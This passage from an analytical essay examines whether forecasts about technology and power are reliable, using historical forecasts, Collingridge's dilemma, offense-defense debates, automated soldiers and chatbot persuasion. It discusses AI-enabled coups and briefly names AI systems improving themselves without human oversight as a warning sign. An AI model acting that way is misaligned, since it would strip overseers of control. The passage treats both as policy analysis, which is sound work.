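| Internet | Stoll: no network will change how government works | Between a state and its people | 1995 | Networks changed policing, campaigns and public services | Wrong |
| Internet | Barlow: governments' barriers online will soon fail | Between a state and its people | 1996 | China's barriers still work on most people | Wrong |

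Of the 17 forecasts, four were right, five mixed and eight wrong, but several of these verdicts are disputable. Engels's forecast about monarchs and both of Orwell's can be scored only because they named an event instead of a year. Smith's forecast was more about training than about guns. The verdicts on Kennedy's two depend on what he meant by a nuclear capacity and by a test ban. A strict judge could throw out all of these, which would leave one forecast right and five wrong. A generous judge could count the mixed ones as right, which would make nine right out of 17. The hit rate therefore ranges from 17 to 53 percent, depending only on the judge.

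All four correct forecasts concerned war or weapons rather than beliefs or companies. The mistakes were in both directions. Kennedy and Barlow expected power to spread more than it did, while Orwell expected colonized peoples to lose what little power they had. Either pattern could easily be due to chance.

### What a short record can prove

Suppose someone made six forecasts and got four right, a hit rate of 67 percent. A person whose true rate was only 22 percent would still get at least four right about one time in 40, and a person whose true rate was 96 percent would get four or fewer right about equally often. The exact 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from 22 to 96 percent, so six forecasts are too few to distinguish an excellent forecaster from one who does worse than a coin flip.

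Excluding the mixed verdicts, four of the table's 12 forecasts were right, and the same calculation gives an interval from about 10 to 65 percent. Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the forecasts are independent and drawn at random from all those people made. Engels, Harbord, Orwell and Kennedy each appear twice among the 12, and most of the forecasts survive because their authors were famous. It would take about 200 randomly chosen forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60 percent of the time from a coin toss.

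### How far a label should move a belief

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster correctly labels 60 percent of the capabilities that will centralize power and 60 percent of those that won't. A funder is considering 100 capabilities and thinks half of them will centralize power. The forecaster labels 30 of those 50 "centralizing," along with 20 of the other 50. So 30 of the 50 "centralizing" labels are correct, and the funder should raise the probability that a capability with that label will centralize power from 50 to 60 percent.

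If the funder starts out thinking that only 20 of the 100 will centralize power, the forecaster labels 12 of those and 32 of the other 80. Only 12 of the 44 labels are correct, so the belief should move from 20 percent to about 27 percent. In general, if p is the belief beforehand and h is the hit rate, the new belief is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h))

A shift of seven points matters only if it changes the decision, for instance because the funder rejects anything with more than a 25 percent chance of centralizing power. If a second forecaster with the same hit rate independently reached the same view, the estimate should rise from 27 to 36 percent. Two forecasters who both took their view from Orwell's essay on the atom bomb would not be independent. The 60 percent hit rate may also be too high, since Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than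 they predicted the technologies themselves.

### Deciding before the effects are clear

If the funder waits until the effects are clear, it may be too late to change them. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025), and that once people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution. Now that everyone knows about the pollution, too many other things depend on cars for change to be easy.

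American radio followed a similar course. Regulators could easily have protected the university and civic stations in the mid-1920s, but few people knew then how large the networks would become. A decade later, protecting those stations was much harder. The Nation's worry in 1922 about who controlled the stations would have been reason enough to act early, even though it was not a forecast.

Collingridge advised people to choose options that let them discover mistakes quickly and undo them easily, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) notes that he also recommended keeping several technical options open, and that many small units leave more room to change course than a few very large ones.

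Croy objects that this advice still requires forecasting. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have budgeted for measuring it either. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could predict the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict those of any car. Those who know very little should try several paths, including some that are easy to correct, and concentrate on fewer as they learn more.

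The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson reviewed about forty years of regulation and found many successes, even with the safety of nuclear power plants, which Collingridge had considered the hardest case. Governments did best when harm followed a physical route that scientists already understood, as when a new engine emits a familiar pollutant. They struggled when the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or when one vague name covered many different things. Parson gives AI as an example of such a name. Effects on power nearly always depend on how people respond, so they are probably among the hardest to foresee.

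It may help to classify particular capabilities instead of AI as a whole. Matthijs Maas proposes this focus in a book on the global governance of AI, which *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews. This still leaves open how to classify a capability, or whether to try.

### Making no classification

Given such a poor record, a funder might decline to label capabilities at all and instead judge them only by their cost, usefulness and safety, since labels can do harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy affected policy. *Against most AI risk analogies* argues that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, and that an analogy often suggests a credible model of AI where none exists. If chatbots became known as "the new radio", the label could influence funding for years after the reasons for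 it had ceased to apply.

But a funder who ignores power will still affect it. Suppose two projects would produce equally useful AI agents, but one agent runs on any computer and the other only on a single company's servers. If the company's version is always slightly cheaper, a funder who looks only at cost will keep choosing it, and after 50 such grants will have helped that company a great deal without deciding to.

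The funder could avoid this without a forecast by splitting the money between the two designs, much as Croy recommends when people know very little. Splitting is not possible for decisions that allow only one answer, such as whether a regulator should approve a merger.

### Classifying by features

Another approach is to look at a capability's own features. Orwell considered the cost of weapons and the availability of countermeasures, and Stanley considers how widely people can train, run and share AI models. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* (2025) that people build technologies that favor defense over attack without handing more power to central authorities. This way of thinking has become common. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, which criticizes it, finds it in the writing of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario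 Amodei, and in an OpenAI project on biological defense.

People can check many features of a technology before anyone knows who will use it. The Franck Report did this when it predicted the end of the American nuclear monopoly.

A technology's features are a much worse guide to what people will do with it. At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, governments agreed to look for weapons that were especially offensive, effective against national defense or threatening to civilians. Time magazine reported that a French delegate called Germany's "pocket battleship" definitely offensive. A German delegate replied by asking about the big ships that had blockaded German ports in the First World War.

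A committee of 14 states had the same trouble classifying poison gas. According to the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), most members considered gas specifically offensive, but others thought it might serve defense equally well. The committee noted that chemicals become weapons only through how people use them. It also condemned incendiary shells, except those designed to shoot down aircraft, so its judgment of similar shells depended on the target.

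Aviation is another warning against classifying a technology by its nature alone. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts that in the 1930s The Economist argued that the case for international control was overwhelming because flying was "supra-national in its very nature". Planes do cross borders easily, but national governments kept control of them. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that AI is mostly neutral between attack and defense, and that its effect depends largely on how developers release a system and how its uses spread.

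The committee on gas did agree unanimously about the threat to civilians, because nobody can control gas after releasing it, whoever uses it. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) call effects of this kind structural and those that depend on people's choices contingent. They argue that the printing press necessarily produced identical copies, but that it split the Church only because reformers translated texts and princes protected the reformers. Even this example is debatable, since Johns found that early printed copies were less reliable than people assume. Qadri and colleagues also accept that the line between the two kinds of effect is open to dispute. Still, the distinction suggests that a capability's features can often show who could obtain it, but that who gains power from it usually depends on people's choices.

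### Adding conditions and a review date

A regulator could instead state the conditions under which a capability would centralize or spread power, and set a date to check them. For example, it could write that face recognition will centralize power in the state, at the expense of its people, if the police can search every public camera without a warrant. It would check again in two years, or sooner if the law changed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers some possible conditions. It sorts scenarios of concentrated power by whether someone intends the outcome, whether that person has the authority to use the capability this way, and whether a human has to approve the action.

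Conditions can make a label meaningless by allowing for any outcome. Matheson's forecast about radio could not have been wrong for this reason, and nobody can refute the claim that AI will centralize power unless people choose otherwise. To avoid this, the regulator has to choose conditions that an outsider can check, and state what result would prove the label wrong. In the camera example, the label would be wrong if the police got unlimited searches and protest organizers were no easier to find two years later.

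Deciding who should review the classifications is harder. Parson argues that rules adopted early, under great uncertainty, have to be adjustable, and that this probably means giving more authority to technical experts and less to elected bodies. An agency that could reclassify AI capabilities whenever it learned something new would hold a good deal of power, and companies would lobby it hard. If it had to publish the conditions and dates for its reviews in advance, everyone could at least see when it ignored them.

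### Automated soldiers

Robots that obey orders could replace people who might refuse them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, make the argument in more detail. The closest precedent is the mass army, which may have helped people win the vote in some countries but not in others.

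An army that didn't classify robots by whether they centralize or spread power would compare them with infantry on price, accuracy and casualties. It could fairly say that nobody knows how robots will affect voting rights in 50 years, because the history of mass armies is so mixed. But it might also buy them without asking whose orders they would obey. *AI-enabled coups* warns that competition between militaries could lead to hasty adoption, and an army that has dismissed most of its infantry can't quickly rebuild it.

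Some features of automated soldiers could spread power, and others could centralize it. If small armed drones are cheap, poor states and rebels can buy them, which spreads power between states and perhaps within them. But if one commander can direct thousands of drones, a ruler needs the cooperation of fewer people, which centralizes power within the state. Countermeasures don't settle which effect is stronger, since a crowd might jam one model and be unable to stop the next.

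The number of people who can refuse an order may matter more than the price of the machine that carries it out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an illegal order to fire on protesters needs the cooperation of five officers, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing. All five obey only 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). If the ruler can send robots alone, the order always goes ahead. If two officials, each as likely to refuse as the officers, must separately approve the robots' use, it goes ahead 49 percent of the time (0.7²). Real officers watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so the assumption of independence is unrealistic. But the example shows how an approval rule could change the odds without any change to the robots.

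A reviewer could therefore make the classification conditional: automated soldiers will centralize power between a state and its people if one person can command them without anyone else's approval. Davidson and colleagues propose other safeguards that a reviewer could check, including more oversight of the most advanced AI projects and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. The review should happen before robots have replaced, say, a tenth of the army, while the army can still fall back on human soldiers.

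A leader planning a coup could try to abolish the approvals first. The approvals are therefore useful only if abolishing them is slow or conspicuous, as it might be if parliament held one of the command codes. Nuclear states have chosen different rules for the same kind of weapon, which shows that such rules are possible but not that they would survive a determined ruler.

### One-to-one persuasion by chatbots

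A chatbot can argue with one person in private and adapt to their answers, whereas radio broadcast the same speech to everyone, so opponents could hear it and reply. Radio is still a useful precedent because its owners, like a chatbot's, could reach millions of people, and the German evidence is unusually good. The same stations reduced the Nazi vote in 1930 and increased it in March 1933.

Instead of classifying a capability, researchers could measure its effect. They could let some users talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy and others to a neutral one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second end up supporting the policy. Dahl's M, the difference between the two, is then 0.02, which would mean two million people if 100 million used the chatbot. Researchers could report only that number without guessing who will control the chatbot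 later. But the company could keep selling persuasion to anyone who paid until somebody decided that the number was too high, and by then many political campaigns might depend on it.

A chatbot's features are again ambiguous. Conversations cost little to run, so thousands of campaigns, churches and clubs could each use their own chatbot to persuade people, and those people could ask another chatbot to check its claims. But most people use a few popular assistants, whose owners can change the answers for everyone at once. Qadri and colleagues add that a chatbot blends its sources into a single answer, so users can't see which views were common in its training data and which were marginal. The features of German radio in 1932 also gave no sign that its effect on voters was about to reverse.

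Chatbots could be classified conditionally, as a technology that will centralize power over what people believe if a few companies serve most users, an owner can secretly change how a chatbot handles political subjects, and outsiders can't test what different users are told. Radio didn't need the condition about testing, because anyone with a receiver could monitor a station. Researchers could test chatbots by sending the same questions from many accounts every week and publishing any changes in the answers. The classification would be wrong if an owner changed the answers and users' opinions didn't shift.

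The German case also suggests that reviews on a fixed schedule can come too late. If someone had reviewed radio every December, the next review after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 would have come more than ten months later. Reviewers should therefore reassess chatbots whenever control of them changes, for example through a new owner or a new law, as well as on a fixed schedule.

### Whether AI is too different

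Both examples are relevant only if we can learn about AI from older technologies, which many people doubt. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and lists the critics' objections. Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also say that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, think the main difference is that AI combines several abilities, such as planning, using tools and helping to develop new technology.

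Speed may be the most important difference between AI and earlier technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people would still think and hold meetings at their usual pace. Its illustration is a twentieth century sped up tenfold, in which President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader in the Cuban missile crisis. If progress does become that fast, the precedents could mislead us about how much early effects matter. Printing helped rebels first, and rulers took decades to build the licensing and censorship that served them later. With AI, institutions would have less time to respond before the next change, so the effects of the first few years might matter more.

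But "AI is different" is also a forecast, and it needs evidence too. Anyone who makes it should say which difference will change who has power, at what level and by when. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests five signs that AI is breaking with the past:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well models perform.
- AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight.
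- Harm grows faster than audits and other oversight can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data stop limiting progress.
- Change overwhelms labor markets, schools and laws within months, before they can adapt.

The signs about oversight and adaptation are the most directly relevant to power. Makrehchi also argues that history has no example of a complete break, only rapid changes that societies eventually absorbed. This is weak reassurance, because a complete break could still happen for the first time, and absorbing a rapid change can take longer than a lifetime.

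Discarding the precedents would weaken the arguments of both pessimists and optimists. Anyone who rejects radio as a precedent for chatbots can't then cite the mass army to show that automated soldiers will end democracy. Hatz argues that a precedent can help even where it doesn't fit. For example, if controls on uranium worked because uranium is hard to obtain and process, similar controls may fail for software that anyone can copy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar approach. It draws on the history of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented data, but says AI companies won't necessarily follow the same path.

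A writer's choice of precedent can determine much of the conclusion. *Silicon Sovereigns* criticizes Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* for basing its case for public control of AI on the space race, in vitro fertilization and the early internet. It suggests that limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example of control, and that water systems and electricity grids would have been better examples of widely shared benefits.

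The claim that AI is too different from past technologies for them to serve as precedents is strongest for automated soldiers. Machine guns and tanks let fewer soldiers do the work of many, but armies still needed people to operate them, so there is no precedent for a ruler who needs almost nobody to fight. The claim is weaker for persuasion, where it still matters who controls the message and who can answer it. But radio offers little guidance about a system that can tell every listener something different.
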